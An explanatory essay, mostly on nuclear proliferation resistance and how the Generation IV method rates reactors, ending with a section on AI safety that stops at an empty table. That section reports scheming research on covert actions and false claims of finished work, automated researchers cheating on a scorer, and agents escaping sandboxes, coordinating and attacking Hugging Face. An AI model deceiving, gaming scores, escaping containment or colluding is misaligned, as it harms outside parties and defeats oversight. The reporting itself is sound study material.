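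Having a power programme made little clear difference to success either. Four of the nine states that had one during their weapons effort got the weapon, compared with three of the eight that had none. With so few cases, the comparison is sensitive to how a single country is classified. Miller counted North Korea among the states without a power programme, which is debatable because a foreign consortium briefly worked on power reactors there. Moving it to the other group would make the success rates 50 per cent for states with a programme and 28.5 per cent for those without.

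Miller's explanation is that a power programme makes weapons technically easier to develop but politically harder. Foreign intelligence services watch reactors, and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. To test the effect of intelligence scrutiny, he examined 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. The agencies underestimated the weapons effort in 15 per cent of assessments of countries with power programmes and 52 per cent of assessments of countries without them. They overestimated it in 48 per cent of assessments where there was a power programme and 15 per cent where there was not. So the agencies were more suspicious of countries with power reactors, but their suspicions were not always accurate. States that pursued weapons alongside a power programme were under American sanctions in 29 per cent of years, compared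 with 9 per cent for those that pursued weapons without one.

Some advocates of nuclear power have gone further and cited Miller as proof that a country becomes less likely to seek weapons once it has reactors. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, correctly objects that he did not find this. He found no reliable difference in either direction.

### Sweden, France and the control of fuel

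These figures support the view that a government's aims and foreign relations matter more than whether it has a nuclear power station. They do not show whether proliferation-resistant design works, because Miller compared countries with and without power reactors, regardless of reactor type. His case histories are more relevant to that question.

Sweden set up its power programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, with plutonium as a by-product of electricity. It planned to use heavy-water reactors, but the heavy water came from the United States, and military use would have violated the spirit of the two countries' agreement. By 1963 Swedish officials had worked out that light-water reactors made more financial sense. Those reactors would produce plutonium less suited to weapons and need enriched fuel from the United States, which was supplied subject to American inspections.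 The US government kept the price of that fuel low to encourage this choice. Sweden's growing dependence was one of several reasons why it never built a weapon.

French officials chose a gas-cooled graphite reactor because it could make weapon-grade plutonium without foreign supplies. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions, and France built its bomb.

The type of reactor mattered in both countries. In Sweden it became a lasting obstacle because another government controlled the fuel. Sweden could not have ended that dependence without an enrichment plant, which is expensive and would have attracted attention. Acton's examples lack this kind of obstacle. The owner of a CANDU can go back to natural uranium without anyone's help.

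Taiwan was in a position like Sweden's when the United States pressured it over its weapons programme. At a meeting in 1977, most of the officials present said that Taiwan had to accept the American demands, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and Washington controlled the fuel. The United States also threatened to cut off aid and abandon its security commitment.

The evidence is less reassuring for countries that make their own fuel. India, Pakistan and South Africa used their power programmes to justify the plants that later produced their weapon material. Miller also cites data on 21 countries that built enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring weapons, 15 of which had power programmes. Such a country has *nuclear latency*, the ability to build a weapon at fairly short notice, and can remain at that stage without being counted as having a weapons programme.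 Miller answers, correctly, that a country without weapons cannot start a nuclear war, but its neighbours may still have to plan for the possibility that it will build them.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency* suggests that past proliferation cases may be a poor guide here. It observes that, until recent years, cases inside the NPT came from secret programmes with little or no direct link to declared civil ones. The need to ask whether a declared programme is really peaceful is newer. South Korea's programme could become an example. *Nuclear Newcomers Club*, from the Russian think tank PIR Center, reports plans for talks on lifting the limits on South Korea's fuel-cycle work. The centre believes lifting them would open the way to weapon material, though it has its own reasons to be alarmed, since it calls North Korea an ally of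 Russia.

### Delay, warning and politics

Defenders of built-in barriers reply that delay and cost can still change a government's decision, partly because the government may get a new leader or a better offer in the meantime. Pilat accepts this but expects technical difficulty to work best against states that are not technologically advanced. The IAEA's PRADA study likewise found that how robust a barrier is depends on the state's capabilities.

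This creates a diplomatic problem. Advanced countries may say that they do not need such features, and poorer ones may ask why the rules apply only to them. Pilat thinks cheap features that hardly disturb the operator have the best chance of general acceptance, but these may also be cheap to abandon.

Acton already grants that making diversion harder is useful, so the value of delay answers his objection only where a design feature actually causes delay. Breaking open a sealed core would take time, but ordering different fuel for a CANDU reactor would take almost none. The reply therefore fails for his main examples.

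He also grants that better detection is useful, but a warning helps only if someone acts on it. In the 1970s the United States objected when Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan tried to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology for what they described as power programmes. According to Miller, it at least partly succeeded in every case, either stopping the exports or obtaining stricter safeguards. The outcome was worse in North Korea, where American intelligence noticed a new reactor in 1982 and realised two years later that it was larger than first thought and better suited to making plutonium. Washington was not convinced that North Korea wanted weapons until 1989, and it mobilised international action in 1992. The IAEA concluded that by then the country had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

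One reply is that engineers and diplomats should work together, which Acton himself recommends. He wanted political scientists to help assess new designs, and he wanted assessors who would not simply defend decisions already made, as he thought Areva's assessors had done. A year later, in *Evidence to the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future* (2010), he called political judgment the key to assessing proliferation risks. He also wanted politicians to decide how much weight to give non-proliferation against cost. The Generation IV forum had treated all its goals as equally important, and since only one of them concerned proliferation, he thought the forum had in effect pushed the subject aside.

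Political barriers can fail too, which Acton's argument makes easy to forget. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s and then waived them when it had other priorities. Its hold over fuel and reactors has also weakened. In 2017, American companies had won export orders for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, still judges that Washington has generally used a mixture of coercion and reassurance to keep worried allies from acquiring nuclear weapons. But a future American government could be less willing to use either. A barrier that is hard to remove is worth having in case that happens, even if its owner could eventually remove it.

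Acton does not accept that governments can develop the technology first and leave the politics for later. He warned that new fuels and reactors that are safe only when the owner uses them in the "right" way could create more opportunities for proliferation, unless political measures against misuse succeeded at the same time. In *Nuclear Power, Disarmament and Technological Restraint* (2009), he called for a debate about whether some technologies are too sensitive to deploy, whatever their economic benefits. Governments would need to have that debate early for burner research, because they cannot take back what breeder designers have already learned from it.

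## Measuring proliferation resistance: the Generation IV method

Acton wanted assessors who would not simply defend decisions already made, but they would also need a way to tell a resistant design from a weak one. When the Generation IV International Forum compared candidate reactors for its 2002 roadmap, it could judge their proliferation resistance only roughly, because specialists had no accepted way to measure it. That December, the forum set up a working group to develop one. The group issued a detailed method in 2006, tried it on an imaginary fast reactor, and then published the current version, Revision 6, as *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011).

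Analysts who use this method assume that the host state has already decided to make a weapon. They work out how it could use a particular nuclear system to do so, and how hard each way would be. They do not estimate how likely the state is to make that decision, which Acton would consider more important. The forum leaves this to the national agencies that assess threats, which is reasonable because an engineer cannot predict the governments that will own a plant during its lifetime. But it means that a good result is no evidence that the buyer is trustworthy.

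Specialists disagree about how far such an assessment can guide decisions. The working group wants designers to use it to improve their reactors and officials to use it to choose between options. A committee of the US National Academies found it useful for fewer purposes and noted that policy makers had mostly used other kinds of analysis.

### From a threat to a list of pathways

Safety engineers start with something that could go wrong, such as a burst pipe, then study how the plant would respond and what damage would follow. The working group borrowed this structure, so its analysts define a threat, study the system's response and compare the outcomes. A separate part of the method covers theft and sabotage and has its own measures: the attackers' chance of success, the harm they could cause and the resources needed to guard against them.

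A threat consists of a state and a strategy. The standard host state has no nuclear weapons and has accepted IAEA safeguards, including the additional protocol. Analysts describe its skills, money, uranium supplies and industry, and what kind of arsenal it wants. The analysis usually ends at the state's first weapon. The state could divert material or misuse a plant, either secretly or openly after a breakout, or it could build a hidden copy of equipment from a declared plant. Including this last strategy makes the Generation IV method broader than INPRO, which does not examine secret plants.

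Buying a nuclear system can make a country more capable. A country that has never reprocessed fuel will know much more about reprocessing after running a plant for ten years. The forum therefore asks analysts to state whether they are describing the country before or after it acquires the system.

The analysts next divide the system into parts, such as a reactor, a fuel store or the transport between them, and look for *targets* in each. A target may be material the state could divert, equipment it could misuse, or technology it could copy. The analysts count waste as a target even when it contains very little plutonium, because the state could send extra plutonium into the waste and recover it later. They also count small flows of material, because the state could take a little at a time over a long period.

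For each target, the analysts build one or more pathways to a weapon. A complete pathway has three stages: acquiring the material, processing it into a usable form, and making the weapon. Most assessments do not examine the last stage in detail. The analysts break the stages into *segments*, such as removing fuel from a pond or dissolving it in a hidden plant. Some segments take place inside the declared system and others outside it.

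The outside segments matter because a state can secretly copy a declared plant. A state with a declared enrichment plant has a legitimate reason to order centrifuge parts, so foreign customs officers may overlook the extra parts it orders for a secret plant. Its engineers also learn to run the machines. Inspectors at the declared plant might see nothing wrong.

A large nuclear site has too many pathways to study them all, so analysts group similar targets and examine either a typical one or the worst one from each group. They have to document why they dismissed the rest, because an assessment that overlooked the easiest pathway would make the system appear safer than it is.

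### Six measures and their example scales

Analysts describe each pathway with six measures, four of which depend mainly on intrinsic features. *Technical difficulty* is how hard the work is, given the skills and equipment it requires. *Proliferation cost* is the money and staff the state would need, and *proliferation time* is the minimum time the project would take. *Fissile material type* ranks the material by its usefulness in a weapon.

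The two detection measures depend on both intrinsic features and extrinsic measures. *Detection probability* is the chance of detecting the state's actions along the pathway. *Detection resource efficiency* compares the inspection effort a system needs with, for example, the electricity it produces.

The Generation IV International Forum gives example scales for turning each estimate into one of five ratings. A higher rating always means more resistance.

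| Measure | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty (chance of failure) | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–95% | 95–100% |
| Cost (yearly share of the military budget) | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–100% | Over 100% |
| Time | Under 3 months | 3 months to 1 year | 1–10 years | 10–30 years | Over 30 years |
| Material type | Highly enriched uranium | Weapon-grade plutonium | Reactor-grade plutonium | Deep-burn plutonium | Low-enriched uranium |
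| Detection probability | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–95% | 95–100% |
| Detection resource efficiency (gigawatt-years of electricity per inspector-day) | Under 0.01 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.04–0.1 | 0.1–0.3 | Over 0.3 |

These scales are only suggestions, and analysts may choose others that suit the threat. Technical difficulty depends on the state as well as the plant. A country that already runs a commercial centrifuge plant can build a secret one more easily, and the difficulty rating should fall as the state's engineers learn.

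The material scale reflects what a state would prefer to use for its first few weapons. Highly enriched uranium rates worst because it emits very few neutrons, which makes a weapon easier to design and more likely to work the first time. *Deep-burn plutonium* has spent so long in reactors that only about 43 per cent of it consists of the isotopes that split most easily, compared with about 70 per cent of reactor-grade plutonium. It rates high for proliferation resistance, but the forum warns that a state could still use it in a weapon.

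Analysts rate the material as it would be at the end of processing, usually as metal. Suppose a state diverts low-enriched reactor fuel and enriches it further at a hidden plant. The pathway's material rating is very low because it ends with highly enriched uranium, even though the original fuel was useless in a weapon. The ratings for difficulty, time and detection reflect the protection that the original fuel provided.

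The scale has no separate category for HALEU. Its example of low-enriched uranium contains about 5 per cent uranium-235, and its example of highly enriched uranium about 95 per cent. Analysts have to place fuel enriched to nearly 20 per cent somewhere in between, and Kemp's group and the American Nuclear Society would probably disagree about where.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a state hides uranium targets in a fast reactor, takes them out a few months later and separates the plutonium at a secret site. The numbers in this example are invented, and the arithmetic assumes that success or detection in one segment does not affect the chances in another.

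| Segment | Chance of technical failure | Chance of detection | Chance of detection after a design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the targets in | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Taking them out | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| Separating the plutonium | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Whole pathway | 50% (medium) | 72% (medium) | 94% (high) |

The state succeeds only if it completes all three segments. Its chance of doing so is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50 per cent, which leaves about a 50 per cent chance of failure. Its chance of escaping detection in all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 28 per cent, so the chance of detection is 72 per cent.

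Now suppose the designer changes the reactor so that everything leaving the core must pass one detector and one camera. The chance of noticing the targets as they come out rises from 50 to 90 per cent. The state's chance of escaping detection falls to 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7, or about 6 per cent, and the rating goes from medium to high. The change need not make the plutonium any worse or the chemistry any harder, so the four intrinsic measures can stay the same.

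Those measures show only modest resistance here. If the project cost $120 million over 18 months, the state would spend $80 million a year. The forum puts the military budget of a country that has reactors but no wider fuel cycle at roughly $2 billion, so the project would take 4 per cent of that budget each year, which rates as very low. Eighteen months rates as medium. Uranium that spends only a few months in the reactor would yield weapon-grade plutonium, which rates as low.

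Assuming that the checks are independent can make a system look better protected than it is, because a state that bribes one official or falsifies one set of records may defeat several checks at once. In the worst case, any trick that defeated the best check would also defeat the weaker ones, and the overall chance of detection would be only 50 per cent before the design change and 90 per cent after it. Detection would still improve, so the designer could be fairly confident that the new layout was worth having.

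The 94 per cent total also doesn't show when the alarm comes. An alarm when the targets leave the reactor comes before the state has separated any plutonium, which gives other governments more time to respond than an alarm at the secret site, which may come too late.

Detection resource efficiency is calculated differently, by dividing the electricity a reactor produces in a year, in gigawatt-years, by the inspector-days it needs. A reactor that produces one gigawatt all year and needs 20 inspector-days scores 1 divided by 20, or 0.05, which is medium. A small reactor that produces a tenth as much and needs the same 20 days scores 0.005, which is very low. If the single opening cut the inspection work at the large reactor from 20 days to eight, the reactor's score would rise to 0.125, which is high.

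The Generation IV International Forum recognises that this scale has drawbacks. It implies that every gigawatt-year should need about the same amount of inspection. It can also favour a reactor that gets its fuel from a factory elsewhere over one with a fuel plant on site, because the assessment may leave out the off-site factory. And it can penalise a design for a feature that makes diversion harder. Pebble fuel, for example, is hard to divert because it comes in many small pieces, but counting them takes a lot of inspection. A reactor with a poor efficiency rating may therefore strain the IAEA's budget without being easy to misuse.

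### Comparing pathways without a total score

The working group refused to combine the six ratings into one weighted total, because the weights would depend on what the state wanted. A government that feared sanctions would care a great deal about detection, but one in the middle of a breakout would hardly care. Other analysts have used weighted totals, which are simpler, since the late 1970s.

Analysts instead compare the pathways in pairs. In a sample table from the Generation IV International Forum, one pathway is at least as easy as another on every measure and takes less time. A state would have no reason to choose the slower one, whatever its preferences, so analysts can give it less attention. A third pathway is technically easier than the first, but it would take more than ten years and is much more likely to lead to detection. A state's choice between the first and third depends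 on how patient it is and how much it fears discovery. Analysts keep both, along with any other pathways they can rank only by guessing at the state's preferences.

The Generation IV method also keeps the results for each threat separate. A system may do well against secret diversion but badly after a breakout, and averaging the two results would hide that difference. Anyone who wants an overall verdict has to judge which threat matters more for the country concerned.

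INPRO also avoids an overall score, but the Generation IV method gives a designer more help in choosing between two layouts. It can show whether a new layout closes the easiest pathway or only makes an already difficult one harder. It is less useful to a minister who wants to know which reactor is best, because one type may do better against diversion by a cautious state and another against a breakout.

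### A test on an imaginary fast reactor

The working group tested the method on the Example Sodium Fast Reactor, a hypothetical sodium-cooled fast reactor with its own fuel processing plant. The PRPP Working Group's *Overview of PR&PP Case Study for the Example Sodium Cooled Fast Reactor* (2011) describes a series of studies, the most comprehensive in 2007 and 2008. The group wanted to apply the method to an entire system, check that it worked with different amounts of design detail, give later users an example, and identify what still needed work.

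The 2007–2008 study covered secret diversion, secret misuse, breakout and theft. For breakout, the analysts considered four strategies. The state could divert the low-enriched uranium supplied to the system, misuse the reactor in either of two ways, or misuse the fuel processing plant.

Breakout turned out to complicate the measure of time. A government may plan from the start to leave the NPT once its preparations are complete, or it may leave in a hurry because inspectors have found something. A government in a hurry may change its plant to speed up production or switch to a different target. Cost, time and technical difficulty hinder a government less if it will accept a crude weapon made from reactor-grade plutonium than if it wants a reliable arsenal. The same reactor can therefore get different ratings depending on why the government breaks out and what kind of weapon it will accept.

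Most of the lessons the Generation IV International Forum published in Revision 6 are about how to do an assessment. The group found that descriptive analysis was useful even for a preliminary design, and that every study should begin with it. Analysts needed experts on the plant as well as on safeguards and security. They also needed more detailed guidance and more standardisation, which conflicts somewhat with letting them choose their own scales.

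The analysts often had to assume details that nobody had designed yet, such as how long a door would delay an intruder. The most practical lesson was that they could write these assumptions down as requirements for the engineers. If the finished door was weaker than assumed, somebody would have to strengthen it or redo the assessment. An early study can therefore guide the design even though its estimates are rough.

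Nobody had built the reactor, so no operator or inspector could compare the test's estimates with experience at the plant. The test could show that specialists were able to apply the method to a whole system, but not that their estimates were right.

### What the reviews of six reactor types found

The working group then reviewed the six types of reactor that the forum's members are developing. It published its first reviews in 2011 and began updating them in 2017, mainly because many companies had started work on small and advanced reactors. The last updated review, on molten-salt reactors, came out in 2023. A companion report from the Generation IV International Forum deals with matters common to all six types and adds microreactors and cyber threats to the 2011 topics.

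These reviews describe strengths and weaknesses in general terms. The main conclusions on proliferation resistance come from *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection White Papers*, a summary by working group members Cipiti, Cheng and colleagues.

| Reactor type | What would hinder a host state | What needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-cooled fast reactor | Recycling does not separate plutonium from the minor actinides, and operators do not take fuel assemblies apart at the reactor. | The fuel contains a lot of plutonium. |
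| Lead-cooled fast reactor | The core stays sealed during operation, and one small design keeps its fuel for life. | The fuel contains recycled plutonium. |
| Molten-salt reactor with liquid fuel | One significant quantity would require a large amount of highly radioactive salt. | There are no fuel assemblies to count, and uranium and plutonium are hard to measure in the salt. |
| Supercritical water reactor | Cameras can see the fuel assemblies in any position, and inspectors already know how to safeguard similar reactors. | Some versions could breed plutonium, and HALEU would make the fuel slightly more attractive. |
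| Sodium-cooled fast reactor | Inspectors can count the assemblies, and handling them under sodium takes special equipment. | Uranium blankets can produce high-quality plutonium. |
| Very-high-temperature reactor | One significant quantity would require tonnes of fuel, with a volume of tens of cubic metres. | In pebble versions, inspectors cannot easily track every piece of fuel. |

A state would have to divert between 50,000 and 100,000 fuel pebbles from a very-high-temperature reactor to get one significant quantity of uranium or plutonium, and nobody has an industrial process ready for extracting the material from this kind of fuel. Inspectors can therefore tolerate some uncertainty about individual pebbles if they follow the overall flow. Cipiti and colleagues recommend treating the pebbles partly like a bulk material and watching the whole system that handles them.

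For molten-salt reactors, the amount of on-site processing makes the biggest difference. If the operator removes fission products from the liquid fuel on site, inspectors have to follow material through both a reactor and a chemical plant. A design without this processing needs new salt every four to eight years. Much of the measurement problem then moves to wherever the old salt is treated, and an assessment that covered only the reactor site would miss that part.

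Some of the advantages listed in the reviews are less convincing. Cipiti and colleagues credit the lead-cooled reactor with a fuel cycle that needs no enrichment. But the reactor uses recycled plutonium, so it depends on reprocessing, which INPRO rates, like enrichment, as highly attractive for a weapons programme. Pilat also found that leaving plutonium mixed with other actinides is only a modest barrier.

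Acton's objection also applies to the sodium-cooled reactor. Cipiti and colleagues think designers and inspectors can deal with the risk from uranium blankets by adding minor actinides to the blankets and using existing safeguards. But an owner that makes its own fuel could leave the actinides out. Safeguards might reveal the omission, so they are more dependable than the added actinides as long as the state still admits inspectors.

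The committees developing each reactor also helped to review it. They described its design and fuel cycle, then assessed it with the working group. This gave the analysts drawings and data that outsiders might never have seen, but a committee that wants its reactor built has an interest in a favourable account. Cipiti and colleagues say the studies help to explain the features that make each system "a very unattractive and the least desirable route" to weapon material. That phrase comes from the forum's own goal for its reactors, and using it this way assumes that all six have met the goal. The reviews are more useful as lists of problems for designers to solve.

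### How far to rely on expert judgement

Nobody has a record of thousands of attempted diversions from which to calculate a detection probability, so specialists estimate it. The Generation IV International Forum calls these estimates subjective, and small differences of opinion can change a rating. In the invented example, an expert who put the original chance of noticing the targets on their way out at 56 per cent instead of 50 would get a total of 75.4 per cent, which would raise the rating from medium to high.

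The forum warns that without a formal procedure, experts tend to underestimate uncertainty, cling to first impressions and follow their colleagues. Revision 6 therefore sets one out. A facilitator with no stake in the result recruits four to six experts with different specialities and opinions, and trains them in the method. Each expert receives the same description of the threat and the plant, works alone, and records an estimate, the reasons for it and the uncertainty. The facilitator circulates a draft that shows where the experts disagree. After a second draft, the experts meet and try to reach a consensus.

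This is much better than asking a few colleagues for their opinions, because readers can see who assumed what. It is also affordable, although large exercises in other fields have involved up to hundreds of experts, taken years and cost millions of dollars. A group from Los Alamos and elsewhere ran a formal exercise like this on the example fast reactor and reported it in 2008.

However, a good procedure cannot make up for missing experience. The forum mentions weather forecasting as another field that uses expert judgement in this way. A forecaster who predicts hail finds out the next day whether it fell and can improve, but an expert who gives a secret diversion a 30 per cent chance of detection may never learn whether the figure was reasonable. If five such experts agree, this shows that they think alike, but it is weaker evidence than a record of correct predictions.

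Secrecy makes checking even harder. The IAEA's assumptions about how a state would hide a diversion are confidential, and weapons laboratories classify the best ways of processing material. Analysts can avoid these details by using broad categories, as in the scale for material type, but the forum accepts that this makes the conclusions approximate. For more precision, analysts have to use secret information and publish only a summary.

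A designer can tolerate these weaknesses because the same experts can compare two layouts of one reactor under the same assumptions, and many of their errors will affect both results. Comparing a "medium" from one team with a "high" from another is much riskier when the second team studied a different reactor, chose different scales and assumed a more capable state.

### Reprocessing and the choice of method

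The choice of method can affect the answer as much as the choice of experts. SAPRA, a French method that Dominique Grenèche described in 2008, evaluates the barriers in a nuclear system instead of following pathways through it. The two approaches could lead to opposite conclusions about reprocessing, for example.

A country that reprocesses its spent fuel separates plutonium now but buries waste that contains little of it. Without reprocessing, the plutonium is never separated, but the country eventually buries it in spent fuel whose protective radiation fades over the centuries. If analysts add up the barriers at every stage, reprocessing may score better, because strong barriers around the buried waste can compensate for weak ones at the reprocessing plant. The barriers around the waste make no difference if analysts look for the easiest pathway instead, because a determined state will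 go to the separated plutonium.

Both approaches involve a judgement about how much weight to give different periods. Someone worried about the next twenty years has good reason to prefer the pathway approach, because the state can choose where to attack, while those more concerned about plutonium in old repositories may want to give later centuries more weight. Neither preference follows from the physics, so a government that quotes a favourable result for reprocessing should also say how the assessors treated the buried fuel.

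### What policy makers actually used

A committee of the US National Academies examined whether methods like these help officials. It called them *predefined frameworks*, in which analysts score each step of the fuel cycle against a fixed list of attributes and combine the scores by a method set in advance. The Generation IV method fits this description only partly, because analysts can choose their own scales and do not reduce the result to one score.

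The National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013) found that technical questions about a host state and its fuel cycle are a relatively small part of non-proliferation policy. Questions about resistance alone are an even smaller part, because proliferation risk also depends on the host state.

Policy makers used technical advice, but the National Research Council reported that they had repeatedly chosen studies made for the case at hand. As far as the committee could tell, these studies were systematic but did not follow a predefined framework. This is evidence of what officials found convenient, but it does not prove that the case-by-case studies were more accurate. A tailored study can answer a minister's exact question, but it is harder to compare with an earlier study by another team.

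Missing information limits both kinds of study. The position of a pipe or a transport route can determine how easily a state could divert material, but nobody knows these details until engineers have designed the plant. The committee thought American analysts were unlikely to get them readily even after construction, especially from some of the countries that worried the United States most. The method works better for a designer with all the drawings than for a foreign government assessing a plant whose owner will not share them.

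The committee still saw value in using the frameworks to compare fuel cycles. According to the National Research Council, analyzing intrinsic barriers can show where a fuel cycle has little resistance, so that governments can apply safeguards or other extrinsic barriers there. The working group intended a similar use. The two groups disagree mostly about how often officials have questions that such a comparison can answer.

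A team from several American laboratories had already used the Generation IV method to compare four general types of reactor with various fuel cycles. The results were not public when Revision 6 came out, but team members shared what they had learned about using the method. They advised policy makers to look at a reactor's whole fuel cycle, including where the fuel comes from and where it goes after use.

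The team concluded that designers directly influence only three of the six measures: material type, detection probability and detection resource efficiency. The last two concern inspection, which supports Zentner's view that engineers can contribute most by making plants easier to verify. However, Zentner was a member of both the team and the working group, so this is not independent confirmation.

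### Comparing pathways is not certifying a reactor

The developers never meant the ratings to show whether a reactor is safe to export, which critics say a few uncertain ratings cannot do. The Generation IV International Forum says several times that a rating shows how one pathway compares with another and should not be mistaken for a value judgement on a technology. On this reading, a state would probably find a pathway rated "high" less appealing than one rated "low", but might still be able to complete it.

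This answers much of the criticism. In the invented example, the designer needed to know only that putting everything through one opening would make detection considerably more likely, not whether the true chance of detection was 94 per cent. An expert could be wrong about the exact figures and still give good advice about the layout.

The reply is weaker when officials use the results to choose between reactors, which the forum also encourages. It wants policy makers to see results that distinguish one option from another, and its goal for Generation IV reactors includes how unattractive they should be to proliferators. An official who reads that one reactor has mostly high ratings and another mostly medium ones will naturally prefer the first. Decision makers may not see the caution in the footnotes, and vendors are even less likely to include it in their brochures.

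A government using the method in a purchase could have one independent team assess every competing design against the same threats and publish its assumptions wherever secrecy allows. It should also ask which pathway remains the easiest after each vendor's improvements. The IAEA would then know where to put its cameras, and the buyer's neighbours would know which activities to watch.

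## Building safety into AI systems

Companies that develop artificial intelligence also have to decide how much to build safety into a system and how much to rely on people and software that watch it from outside. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions or write computer code. A model that can also use tools, such as a web browser, and work through a task by itself is called an *agent*.

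One argument for building safety into the model itself is that models are easy to copy. A company trains a model once and then runs thousands of copies, in its own laboratories and for customers around the world. If training has given the model a sound disposition, every copy should have it. Outside checks cover much less, because reviewers read only a sample of what a model writes, and a monitoring program works only where somebody has switched it on. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026, researchers said better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

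Copying also spreads mistakes. If training leaves a fault in the model, every copy has that too.

### Unwilling or unable

A model may be harmless because it is aligned or because it lacks the capability to do harm. *Alignment* means giving an AI system goals and dispositions that lead it to act as its developers or users intend. An aligned model might contain detailed knowledge of biological weapons but refuse to help anyone make one. A model with a *missing capability* would have too little knowledge of the subject to be of use. A cleverly worded request, known as a *jailbreak*, might overcome the first model's refusal, but it cannot extract knowledge that the second model never had.

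Developers limit a model's capabilities and align its behaviour at different stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text and stores what it learns in billions of numbers called *weights*. To leave out a capability, developers remove documents about the subject before pretraining. Alignment mostly comes later, when developers train the model further to shape its behaviour. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In another, developers write principles and train the model to reason about them before it acts.

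Some capabilities are too useful to leave out of an AI system. A model that can find security flaws for programmers to fix can also find them for an attacker. For capabilities like these, a company has to rely on alignment and outside safeguards.

### Training against concealment

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied *scheming*. A model schemes when it pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other aim. Because this is hard to observe directly, they counted *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

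*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini on a short set of written principles. These forbid covert actions and require the model to treat doubtful cases as violations. If the model cannot comply, it should refuse the task and alert someone.

They then tested the models in more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. The training therefore carried over to unfamiliar situations, as a real disposition should. Even so, 0.4 per cent would mean 4,000 covert actions in a million similar tasks, and OpenAI reported that some of the remaining failures were serious.

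Deception fell less, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent, in a test based on ordinary ChatGPT use, which included cases where the model claimed to have finished work it had not done. OpenAI measured deception differently in this test, so the figures are not directly comparable, and it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

One possible reason is that the trained models recognised more often that they were being tested, which by itself makes covert actions less likely. More fundamentally, a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it better. The training clearly changed what the models did in tests, but it is uncertain how far it changed their dispositions.

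### Repairs by automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could do this repair work themselves. They chose ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. The agents were Claude models made by Anthropic, and Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with the company.

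For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour. It then received the results of three to five tests and tried again. Chen and colleagues hid one more test from the agents and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

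On the hidden test, the agents' top method improved the model for all ten failures. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try roughly 150 methods and learn from the results, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed.

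Another experiment was closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. Sonnet's best solution used only about 2,400 examples, whereas training for Llama 2-Chat, an older model, used over 1.4 million human comparisons. However, the early version of Opus had already received some training relevant to alignment.

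These results suggest that repairing a known fault may become quick and cheap if a good test for it exists. This does not apply to faults that nobody has thought to test for. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that much alignment research involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check. They worry that people and AI agents will miss the same errors and become confident in a misaligned model.

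The automated researchers were not fully reliable either. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the cheating they caught produced a reported result, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive *reinforcement learning* on other tasks. Here, a model makes many attempts at a task and is rewarded when it succeeds, which makes it more likely to repeat what it did. Companies use this training to produce agents that can work on difficult problems for a long time, but it can also teach them to cheat, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 showed.

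### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them away from the internet and from one another. But the agents left messages for one another on a shared service for installing software, and then reached the internet through it. Over several days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

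In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could make a stolen answer look legitimate. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they meant to defeat.

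In their written reasoning, the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report describe failures in both the models and the arrangements around them.

| What went wrong | Where the fault lay | What OpenAI found |
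|---|---|---|
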